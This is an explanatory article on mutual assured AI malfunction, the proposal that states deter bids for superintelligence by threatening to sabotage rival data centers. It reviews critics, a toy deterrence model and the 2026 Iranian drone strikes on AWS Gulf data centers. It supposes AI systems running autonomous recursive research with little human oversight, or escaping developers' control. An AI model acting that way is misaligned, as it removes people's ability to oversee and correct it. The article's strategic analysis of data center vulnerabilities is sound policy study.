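# Does mutual assured AI malfunction require data centers to stay vulnerable?

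## What is mutual assured AI malfunction?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed standoff in which states hold back from seeking dominance through artificial intelligence because their rivals would sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) coined the term in *Superintelligence Strategy*, echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks first because the other's surviving weapons would destroy it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. They released the paper's long "expert version" on 7 March 2025 and revised it that April.

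Hendrycks and his co-authors were arguing against a plan that a US congressional commission had proposed in 2024. The commission wanted a state-funded effort to build AI of superhuman intelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project that produced the atomic bomb (Nolan 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*). Hendrycks and his co-authors objected that such a plan "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". In a podcast interview, Hendrycks added that competition between the United States and China had become much closer, so nobody could count on a comfortable lead (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*).

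Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that make up a trained model, and building safeguards against misuse into AI products. Competitiveness covers the ways a state strengthens itself, such as making chips at home and adopting AI in its armed forces. Much of the debate has been about deterrence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes MAIM as probably the most widely discussed answer to the danger of conflict on the way to superintelligence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, still cites the proposal alongside its critics.

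### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of it could accelerate all of its weapons research at once. They distinguish two degrees of advantage that might follow. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most kinds of conflict, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it. A state with a strategic monopoly could dominate all others, including nuclear powers. That would require defeating nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding submarines in the open ocean, locating mobile missile launchers, or building a missile defense that worked.

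That is a high bar, since dozens of warheads might survive even a clever attempt to disable an arsenal, as Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). But the argument can still hold despite some doubt on this point, because a rival government acts on its own expectation of being overpowered, whether or not that expectation is right.

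The state might also fail to control what it builds, which would endanger everyone, including the state itself. So rivals are threatened whether the project succeeds or goes wrong, and either threat gives them a reason to disable it beforehand.

As evidence that states might act on the threat, Hendrycks and colleagues point to the early nuclear age, when Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. These examples show that serious people considered such attacks, but the attacks never happened, and both countries built their arsenals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) cite American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. Those efforts did lead to the use of force, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

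In the last step, a government that expects rivals to wreck its project holds back, because it would gain little by starting. The threat alone could be enough, without any actual sabotage, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, criticized this step. They argued that a state loses its program whether it halts the work itself or suffers sabotage, so the threat may give a determined government little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a government would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would take resources from its research, and that continuing despite milder interventions would reveal its intentions and give others grounds for harsher ones. They doubt that any state would continue under those conditions. Their answer is reasonable, but it relies on delay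 and on the fear of escalation to war, which would be much worse for a state than the money and time lost on a failed project.

### Intelligence recursion as a red line

Deterrence works better when the other side has some idea of what will provoke a response. A red line is an act that a state has said or implied will provoke one. The proposal's main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI research leads AI systems to build their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from AI that only assists human researchers.

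Hendrycks gave a rough calculation in the interview with Frazier and colleagues. Suppose a company with about 200 researchers develops an AI that does world-class AI research, then runs 100,000 copies, each working at 100 times human speed. On paper, that is the labor of ten million researchers, 50,000 times the original staff. Real progress would be slower than the headcount implies, because research also requires experiments, and experiments need chips. Still, a small lead could widen very quickly, and there would be little human oversight while it did. A recursion therefore combines both of the dangers that give rivals a motive for sabotage.

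Critics have two complaints about using recursion as a red line. David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which is too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections run from months to years, and that states could pick an earlier line with a wider margin if it would be faster. The second complaint, reported by Delaney, is that research is automated gradually. A state could add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs slowly, so that no single step looked like the moment to intervene.

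Hendrycks and Khoja see some use in leaving the line vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is limited, though, because everybody would notice a blackout, while a recursion would take place inside a developer's own computers. A rival might be unsure where the line was and whether anyone had crossed it.

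The red line also does not have to be permanent. Hendrycks said in the interview that states might allow such a process much later, under more agreeable conditions such as a multilateral project with clear sharing of the benefits.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a list of hostile steps a state may take, ordered from mildest to most severe. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one with five rungs.

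1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what a rival's AI project is doing and how far along it is. This does no damage in itself, but the choice of any later step depends on it.
2. Covert sabotage. The attacker quietly makes the project go worse, for example by degrading a training run, and hopes that the victim will not identify the cause or the culprit.
3. Overt cyberattack. The attacker disrupts a data center, or the power plant that feeds it, in a way the victim cannot miss.
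4. Physical strikes on data centers or power plants, which military writers call kinetic attacks.
5. Wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

"Maiming attack" is the paper's term for any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to missile strikes. According to the paper, physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes them as the proposal's last resort. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Cyberattacks and other sabotage are therefore important to the proposal because they give a worried government options short of war.

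Hendrycks and Khoja expect a state to begin with mild interventions, which show rising alarm and leave time for talks. For the same reason, they want governments to explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues add that data centers should be far from population centers. In the interview, Hendrycks compared this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the practice of aiming at military bases instead of cities. An attack on a power plant does less harm and provokes less anger if no city depends on it.

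Delaney's own ranking of possible attacks extends to more severe ones: assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and finally a nuclear detonation high in the atmosphere that would ruin electronics across a continent. He thinks each step up is much less likely than the one below.

### Why data centers are the target

A developer trains an AI model by running an enormous calculation over a large body of data, adjusting billions of numbers (the model's weights) until the model performs well. The calculation takes weeks or months on specialized chips. A frontier data center, meaning one built for the most advanced models, houses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips and connects them with a very fast internal network. The chips often use as much electricity as a city, so the site needs a strong grid connection or its own power plant.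 Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, which cooling equipment must remove to keep the chips from failing.

Developers have concentrated training in a few very large sites largely because of the network that connects the chips. Each chip handles only part of the work, and the chips must constantly exchange results to keep the model consistent. If some of them are far away on a slower connection, the rest sit idle while they wait. It is also simpler to arrange power, cooling and skilled staff for one site than for twenty.

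Concentrating AI hardware in data centers makes them targets. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, out of reach of conventional weapons. An attacker could stop the chips without destroying them by cutting off their power or cooling. The automated researchers of an intelligence recursion would run on the same kind of chip, so an attack on data centers could interrupt that process as well as an ordinary training run.

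### Denial, punishment and the nuclear comparison

Strategists distinguish two ways to discourage an act. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a burglar stays home because he knows the safe is too strong to break into. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded.

MAD is deterrence by punishment. Neither superpower could stop the other's missiles, but each kept a second-strike force, typically missiles on submarines, that could survive a first attack and be used in reply. An attacker could destroy its enemy's cities but would lose its own within the hour. MAD works only if populations are vulnerable to attack and second-strike weapons can survive one, which is why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

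MAIM is mostly a form of deterrence by denial. States are supposed to be deterred from a project because they expect sabotage to make it fail. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation and can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. It therefore requires attacks that succeed, but not a second-strike force in the nuclear sense. Punishment clearly enters only toward the top of the escalation ladder, where a state threatens assets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks treats the nuclear parallel lightly and told an interviewer that he used the acronym largely to allude to MAD.

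Preemptive and preventive attacks also differ in timing. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike, and preventively to stop a danger it expects later. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of "preventive sabotage" in 2025, but six months later Hendrycks and Khoja preferred "preemption". "Preventive" fits better in most cases, because a state that trains a powerful model has not attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja do argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. It is uncertain whether other governments would accept this argument, and they concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely seen as a grave escalation.

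### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM refers to two claims. The descriptive claim is that states will sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's bid for superintelligence, and that this will hold them all back. The normative claim is that states should maintain this condition and make it more stable. The 2025 paper defends both, with one section on MAIM as the default regime and another on how to maintain it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that shares authors with the paper and appeared the same week, also defends both. It predicts that MAIM will become the default and urges the United States to expand its capacity for cyberattack to make the threat credible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *New proposal to prevent catastrophic escalation* presents the paper as "a call to action".

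Even the forecast has a stronger and a weaker version. According to the paper's abstract, MAIM "already describes the strategic picture". Two weeks later, Hendrycks told an interviewer that he was describing where the world might be later and was not claiming that China currently thought in these terms. Both statements can be true if states already have the means of sabotage and become willing to use them later, but that willingness is still a prediction.

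Delaney estimates the odds, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If that also happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one researcher's judgment, and the second is an awkward measure of deterrence because a threat that worked perfectly would make an attack unnecessary. They do show that a series of steps can be unlikely to all happen even when each is fairly plausible.

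A low estimate does not settle whether to strengthen or weaken MAIM. Delaney compares three outcomes: a war that turns nuclear, a negotiated slowdown, and an unopposed American race. Someone who thinks AI developers badly need more time to make superintelligence safe may want to strengthen MAIM even at a probability of 25%, while someone who fears nuclear war above all may want to weaken it at any probability.

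The two claims have different consequences for data center owners. If MAIM is only a forecast, it describes data centers as exposed now, and a state that fortified its sites would make the forecast less likely to come true. If MAIM is a recommendation, states should be discouraged from fortifying their sites, and Hendrycks and Khoja do advise against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

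## What has to stay vulnerable, and how vulnerable?

The advice against fortification goes back to the original paper, in which Hendrycks and colleagues call it prohibitive and unwise to make AI projects proof against sabotage by a superpower. They want states to reach formal understandings not to try, and they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent.

They also doubt that fortification could fully succeed. Burying a data center would be expensive, insiders could still sabotage the project, and a rival that could not reach the chips could threaten something else the state values. An understanding against fortification still matters because partial protection might block the milder forms of sabotage and leave missiles as the only option.

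### Open to a superpower, closed to everyone else

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls for developers to guard model weights closely against terrorists and disloyal staff, but it argues that security good enough to keep out another superpower would raise the risk of escalation. Under its proposal, AI projects would be protected well enough to stop a terrorist group but not a first-rank intelligence agency.

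Keeping data centers open to attack by states but closed to terrorists could be difficult in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues list two tasks as tractable that may conflict: preparing cyberattacks on AI data centers, for deterrence, and patching known flaws in developers' computer systems, for information security. A flaw that lets in a foreign agency may also let in a terrorist, and fixing it stops both from using it. The major agencies do have methods that small groups mostly lack, such as exploiting flaws nobody else has found or tampering with equipment before it reaches the site, so there is a range of security that stops terrorists but not major states. That range may narrow, though. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to put skilled hacking within reach of rogue actors, and a developer that can keep out terrorists equipped with such AI will probably be harder for a hostile state to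 hack too.

Delaney gives a more specific upper limit on security. He suggests that people who favor MAIM should not pursue "cybersecurity level 5", the top grade on a scale for AI developers, which means security that can withstand the most capable states. Below that grade, rivals could see more of what a project was doing and their cyberattacks would work better, so they would have less need for missiles. He advises people who would prefer an American race to superintelligence to do the opposite, by hardening data centers in advance and investing in distributed training, in which a developer trains one model on computers at several separate sites.

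### Visible as well as vulnerable

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a framework that keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other". Visibility matters because a state that cannot tell what a rival is doing does not know whether or when it needs to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an opaque, heavily hardened race to lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

Their request to limit hardening is narrower than the original paper's, because it covers only defenses that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. It seems to allow ordinary improvements in computer security and to rule out a giant data center inside a mountain, but they do not say where the limit is. They also say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement.

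They say that security at most AI companies is now lax enough for well-resourced states to get at the companies' information, and that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A rival therefore has several ways to hurt an AI project without touching a data center. But blocking new chips does little to an intelligence recursion that is already running on installed ones, so an attacker must still be able to reach the data centers quickly.

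These are present conditions, and a state could change them. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, mention making AI "intentionally vulnerable to attack" as one way the United States could uphold MAIM. A commenter defending MAIM beneath their article developed the idea. The commenter considers it fortunate that large AI projects currently need vast amounts of computing power in one place, where states can watch and cripple them. If that stopped being true, the commenter suggests, states that valued the stability of mutual vulnerability might still agree to centralize their computing, disclose how much they had and what it was doing, and leave it unhardened.

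The commenter thought a state could impose some of these conditions without an agreement, for instance by threatening to attack any rival that began building a large underground data center. Others would need both sides to consent. This advice goes well beyond preserving the status quo. If better networks made it cheap to spread training across a continent, a state following it would deliberately keep its chips together so that its main rival could still destroy them.

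The commenter also suggested that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap that threatens the weaker state. A state that is sure it can steal its rival's best model has less reason to wreck the project that produced it, so poor protection of the weights could make physical attacks on the data center less likely. But theft would not reduce the danger that the developer loses control of its AI, and might double that danger by giving a second state the same system.

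### How MAIM inverts MAD

Under MAD, the exposed cities served as hostages while the weapons stayed protected. The cities had no part in winning a war, and nobody proposed destroying them merely because they existed.

Under MAIM, a state that accepts vulnerability puts at risk the frontier data centers it needs to keep up with its rivals or gain an advantage over them. A rival would attack a data center to prevent that advantage, and the attack succeeds once the project stops, whether or not anyone retaliates.

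MAIM does require each side's ability to carry out sabotage to survive. If one state could disable the other's hackers and missiles by striking first, only the other's data centers would remain vulnerable. The commenter saw no reason why wrecking a rival's AI project would generally prevent the rival from wrecking the attacker's, and missile launchers do not depend on a frontier data center. Hacking, however, may come to depend on one. If a state's best hackers were AI systems, an attack on the chips that ran them would reduce its ability to retaliate in kind.

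In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND objects to the whole arrangement, writing that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD." In his account, nuclear peace came from each side's second-strike force, which ruled out a successful first strike. Both sides explored first-strike weapons and doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, but their senior leaders always recognized that large nuclear strikes would be futile. MAIM instead makes the first strike the normal means of enforcement. Mazarr would have the United States conceal, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect a preemptive attack to succeed.

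Two other RAND researchers also recommend resilience on the strength of the Cold War record. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take their inspiration from the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, and propose to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem better able to withstand disruption. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most mental work.)

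Hendrycks and Khoja had answered this kind of objection before Mazarr's essay appeared. They were responding to Wildeford and Delaney, who had compared MAIM with MAD on seven features and found that it fell short on most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that MAIM works by preemption, like the American efforts against Iran's nuclear program, so it does not have to meet the requirements of retaliation. They added that MAD itself has worked even though events strained its assumptions in several ways.

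The reply shows why MAIM doesn't need a second-strike force, but it also removes most of the support that the nuclear record might have given MAIM. Decades without nuclear war are evidence about a system in which no state gains by striking first, whereas MAIM's threat is empty unless a state would gain by striking first once a rival came close enough to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja also set a lower standard for MAIM than MAD has met. They hope it can hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence whose stability they can verify.

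Wildeford and Delaney point out another difference, which does not depend on retaliation. A nuclear missile that arrives will almost certainly destroy its target, whereas nobody has ever tried to stop a frontier AI project by force. Even if data centers were undefended, a rival might doubt that an attack would work, and then its threat to attack would not convince others.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

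The most systematic test of the proposal is *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay in which Abecassis raised the worry about very fast recursions. Abecassis draws on deterrence research, including Mazarr's, to set out seven conditions that a deterrent threat must meet, and finds that MAIM has difficulty meeting most of them.

| Condition | Assessment of MAIM in the essay |
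|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Doubtful: AI improves in small steps and across many skills at once, so a model built for ordinary programming also gets better at AI research |
| The other side can monitor the red line | Weak: even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training |
| States can communicate the red line clearly | Weak: the original paper gives examples but no precise definition |
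| The threatening state has the capability to act | Questionable: sabotage would probably only delay a project |
| The threatening state has the will to act | Uncertain for open attacks, though climbing an escalation ladder could demonstrate resolve |
| The threatened cost exceeds the likely gain | Doubtful: a delay is a small cost beside the prospect of global dominance |
| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Mixed: leaders often avoid risk, but fear or ambition could override their caution |

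Vulnerable data centers help with only some of these. They give rivals the capability to attack, and if quiet and cheap attacks would work, a government needs less resolve to order one. They also make racing less attractive, because a project that is easy to wreck is a worse investment. Visibility helps with monitoring. But exposure cannot make a gradual process cross a sharp line or make governments agree on where the line is, so MAIM might still fail even if a state left its data centers wide open.

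Abecassis considers the argument about monitoring circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of a maiming attack gives states the leverage to demand inspections rather than rely on spying alone. But a state can credibly threaten to enforce a line only if it can monitor that line, and it may need the inspections to do so. The MIRI essay says the way out would be to threaten something other than the dangerous project, which Abecassis describes as seemingly unprecedented and likely to be resisted as blackmail.

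A government could probably break out of this circle. If AI companies are as easy to spy on as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, it could learn enough to make a first threat and then bargain for inspections. But then starting the standoff depends partly on poor security at AI companies, and a developer that protected its secrets well could prevent it even if its data centers had no physical defenses.

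### Stopping a project or slowing it down

The doubt about capability is the most serious for the question of vulnerability, because it applies even when the attacker can get in. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis goes through the main kinds of attack and argues that getting in is different from stopping the work.

If an attacker corrupted a training run, the developers would probably notice, perhaps after some time, because they track a model's performance closely during training. They could then go back to the last good copy and continue from there, but they would lose the work done since that copy.

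An attacker might also use malicious software to break the hardware, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. According to Abecassis, Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips would be harder to hit all at once, since they differ in design and belong to several organizations. Their operators could also turn off the power before the malware had spread to most of the chips. Missiles and drones would have the same difficulty covering every target. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

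The 11% figure is only a rough guide to what would happen at a data center. Stuxnet had to stay hidden, so it could not break everything at once. An attacker who did not mind being discovered could attack the power supply, which all the chips in a building share. Chips in a training run also work in sync, so a fault in a few can hold up the rest until engineers isolate it. But these attacks would still only delay training, because the engineers would replace the broken parts, reload a saved copy and carry on.

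Abecassis's other evidence comes from tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies and talk through a crisis. In two of them, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams have commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects, after which both sides continued at a slower pace. Abecassis had not yet encountered a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is small. The games are also limited as evidence about the effects of sabotage, because whoever decides how much damage an attack does has no real case to go by. They are better evidence about how people behave, and in them players regularly chose to sabotage their rivals and kept developing AI after being sabotaged themselves.

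A delay could still be enough if the leading project is not far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. With that gap, a six-month setback would erase the American lead and any early prospect of a strategic monopoly, even if the project survived. But if both sides sabotage each other equally, as in the exercises, the gap stays the same. And a rival that wants to hold a project back for years must keep finding new ways in while the victim learns from each attack.

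Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that even an attack certain to end a project might not deter a state if halting would leave it about as badly off as being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the cost of protection in reply, and add that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If rivals tie their threats to especially risky methods, such as an intelligence recursion, even a state determined to race has a reason to choose safer ones. The threat would then change how states pursue superintelligence, which is a smaller benefit than the original proposal described but still a worthwhile one.

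### How vulnerable is vulnerable enough? An illustration

A small model can illustrate how these arguments fit together. Its numbers are invented, so its results are not estimates about real states.

One state, the racer, decides whether to pursue superintelligence. Another, the rival, decides whether to attack the project. An attack stops the project with probability *s*, so *s* measures how vulnerable the project is. The racer gains *V* if it succeeds and pays *C* to race. If it races, it also suffers *K*, any punishment that the rival adds to the sabotage, whether or not the sabotage works. Holding back is worth zero. A racer that expects an attack therefore expects to receive

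(1 − *s*)*V* − *C* − *K*

and will hold back only if this is below zero, which means that

*s* > 1 − (*C* + *K*)/*V*.

This is the deterrence threshold. The rival makes its own calculation. It would lose *D* if the project succeeded, and attacking costs it *E* in escalation. An attack is worthwhile only if *sD* is greater than *E*, or

*s* > *E*/*D*.

This is the attack threshold. If *V* and *D* are both 100, *C* is 10, *K* is zero and *E* is 40, the deterrence threshold is 0.9 and the attack threshold is 0.4, so there are three possible results.

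| Chance that an attack stops the project | What the rival does | What the racer does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Leaves the project alone | Races without opposition |
| Between 0.4 and 0.9 | Attacks | Races anyway |
| Above 0.9 | Would attack if the racer went ahead | Holds back |

The middle range is troubling because the racer goes ahead and the rival attacks, even though each can foresee what the other will do. At *s* = 0.65, the racer expects to gain 35 − 10 = 25 by going ahead, and the rival expects to gain 65 − 40 = 25 by attacking, so neither has a reason to change course. Similarly, in the tabletop exercises, both sides accepted sabotage as a consequence of continuing.

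More vulnerability is therefore not always safer. A state that weakened its security, raising an attack's chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6, would bring on an attack and deter nobody. Hardening can be just as harmful. A state that lowered the chance from 0.95 to 0.7 would feel safe enough to race but remain exposed enough to attack. To escape attack through hardening alone, it would have to lower the chance below 0.4. In this example, MAIM can work by denial only if an attack on data centers would succeed more than nine times in ten.

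Added punishment relaxes that requirement. If *K* is 30, the deterrence threshold falls to 0.6, and if *K* is 50, it falls to 0.4 and the middle range disappears. But punishment on that scale would probably have to reach beyond AI projects, and the victim would probably respond more fiercely, which would increase *E*.

Higher stakes make the problem worse. If *V* and *D* are both 1,000 while the other numbers stay the same, the deterrence threshold rises to 0.99 and the attack threshold drops to 0.04. Almost any project would then be worth attacking, but the threat of attack would rarely be enough to make a government give its project up. Abecassis makes this point in the MIRI essay, arguing that the more seriously governments take the prospect of total dominance, the less a mere chance of sabotage will deter them.

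The cost of escalation matters as much as the strength of the building. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could commit itself to massive retaliation for a maiming attack. If that raised *E* above 100, the rival would never attack, even if the data center were easy to destroy. The commenter on their article called this "effective hardening" and considered it plausible but destabilizing. A promise by both sides to leave their data centers physically unprotected would accomplish little if either could protect them with a nuclear threat instead.

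### Relaxing the assumptions

The escalation cost depends on the kind of attack, and the basic model allows for only one kind. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the rival, which can choose between a cyberattack that works half the time, with an escalation cost of 10, and a missile strike that works 95% of the time, with an escalation cost of 80. The cyberattack is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to the rival and the missile strike 95 − 80 = 15, so the rival chooses the cyberattack, and the racer goes ahead. If better computer security cuts the cyberattack's chance of success to 5%, the missile strike becomes the rival's best option, and a racer that expects a missile strike will hold back.

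In theory, then, better computer security has strengthened deterrence, the opposite of what the advice from Hendrycks and colleagues and from Delaney implies. Their advice makes sense if the racer can misjudge the threat. If it wrongly thinks the missile threat is a bluff, its territory is struck. With weaker security, the same mistake would have led to a damaged training run. Keeping data centers open to cyberattack may do less to prevent a race than to limit the harm when deterrence fails.

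Another assumption is that both states know *s*. In reality each would act on its own estimate. The rival might give an attack a 95% chance of success while the racer gives it 60%. The racer would then go ahead and the rival would attack, even though the project was vulnerable enough to deter a well-informed government. Such errors are hard to correct, because a state that reveals the flaw it plans to exploit gives the owner a chance to fix it. Deterrence also depends on leaders' attitudes to risk. Abecassis notes in the MIRI essay that cautious leaders might hold back at a lower probability of failure than a simple calculation suggests, while frightened or ambitious ones might accept worse odds.

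The model also has only one round. With several rounds, a rival could try again after a failure, and four independent attempts with even odds would stop a project about 94% of the time, if the rival could tolerate the escalation each time. But the racer could use the same time to rebuild, so the relevant probability is the chance that the project stays stopped for as long as the rival needs. Mazarr also warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent a later attack, so MAIM needs data centers to be vulnerable before that point.

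Bargaining would offer a way out of the middle range. At *s* = 0.65, the racer expects to gain 25. The rival expects to lose 75, because it loses 40 by escalating and has a 35% chance of losing another 100. If the two measure gains in the same units, any deal that gives the racer more than 25 and leaves the rival losing less than 75 is better for both than a race with sabotage. This supports the claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that deterrence can lead to cooperation. But each side would need confidence that the other was keeping the deal, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that two governments with so little trust could easily get that confidence.

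The assumption that halting costs nothing may be the least realistic. If halting costs the racer *H*, the deterrence threshold becomes 1 − (*C* + *K* − *H*)/*V*. With the original numbers and *H* = 10, the threshold is exactly 1, so an attack that isn't certain to succeed could not deter. This expresses the objection by Rehman and colleagues in numbers, and the reply can be expressed the same way. If the need for protection raises the cost of racing from 10 to 30 while *H* stays at 10, the threshold drops to 0.8. If a state that gives up recursion can still do slower AI research worth 20, halting brings a benefit instead of a cost (*H* = −20). With the cost of racing back at 10, the threshold is then 0.7.

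A state has the most to lose from halting if it expects its rival to take the lead. It could then suffer everything it hoped to prevent by racing, and with *H* at 100, no probability of sabotage would be high enough to deter it. A government can safely hold back only if it is confident that it could stop the other side too, so the vulnerability has to exist in both countries, and both governments have to believe in it.

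## How exposed are AI data centers now?

There is no public record of a physical attack on a frontier training site. The closest case was in March 2026, when Iran, under attack by the United States and Israel, used drones to attack data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to banks, governments and other customers. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary by two researchers at RUSI, a British defense institute, this was the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

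### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a nearby strike. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometers of one another (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). If one data center fails, others are supposed to take over its work. But the direct hits in the UAE were in two of that region's three zones, which Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’* identifies as mec1-az2 and mec1-az3.

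Accounts differ on when the strikes happened. The RUSI researchers put them before sunrise, while AWS's first notice, quoted by 404 Media, gave a time of about 4:30 a.m. Pacific, which is afternoon in the UAE. In that notice, AWS said only that "objects" had struck a building and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the site, including its generators, while they put the fire out. Nearly 36 hours after first reporting trouble, AWS confirmed that drones were responsible, according to The Stack. It then described structural damage, disrupted power and, in some places, water damage from the firefighting.

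*Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages affected banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and digital platform stopped working, though the bank blamed a regional IT disruption and did not name AWS. Customers outside the region noticed little.

Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* cites a *Financial Times* report of another drone strike on an AWS data center in Bahrain on 1 April, and a claim by Iranian state media of an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day. Iran also lost a data center on 11 March, when a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck one operated by the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran.

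AWS's forecasts for recovery got steadily worse. Two days after the first strikes, it reported progress at the UAE sites. On 30 April it expected repairs there to take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on 15 September AWS concluded it could not recover anything customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone mec1-az2. The disruption in Bahrain had spread to a second zone in April and taken the whole region offline, which was more than AWS had designed its backups to withstand. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

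Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The Iranian news agency Fars said the Bahrain strike was deliberate and was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Another agency, Tasnim, listed the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among legitimate targets.

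It is unclear how much Iran planned these strikes. The RUSI researchers think it very probably targeted the UAE data centers deliberately, since its drones were hitting other targets fairly precisely, but they doubt that it knew whether American or Israeli forces used them. In the Georgia Tech article, a doctoral student in international security points out that Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain. Defenders intercepted the vast majority, and only four struck data centers, while others hit airports and hotels. Data centers are large and fragile and have no air defenses of their own, so Iran may have just hit what it could.

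### From a cloud site to a training site

Frontier training sites have the same weak points as the data centers in the Gulf, and some of them are worse. Cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines stand in the open, where an attacker can disable them without touching the halls that hold the chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the *Financial Times* that knocking out some of the chillers could take a data center fully offline. Training chips produce more heat in less space than ordinary servers, so they would have to shut down sooner if the cooling failed. The guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders on the ground rather than drones. A frontier data center within drone range is probably at least as easy to disable as a commercial one.

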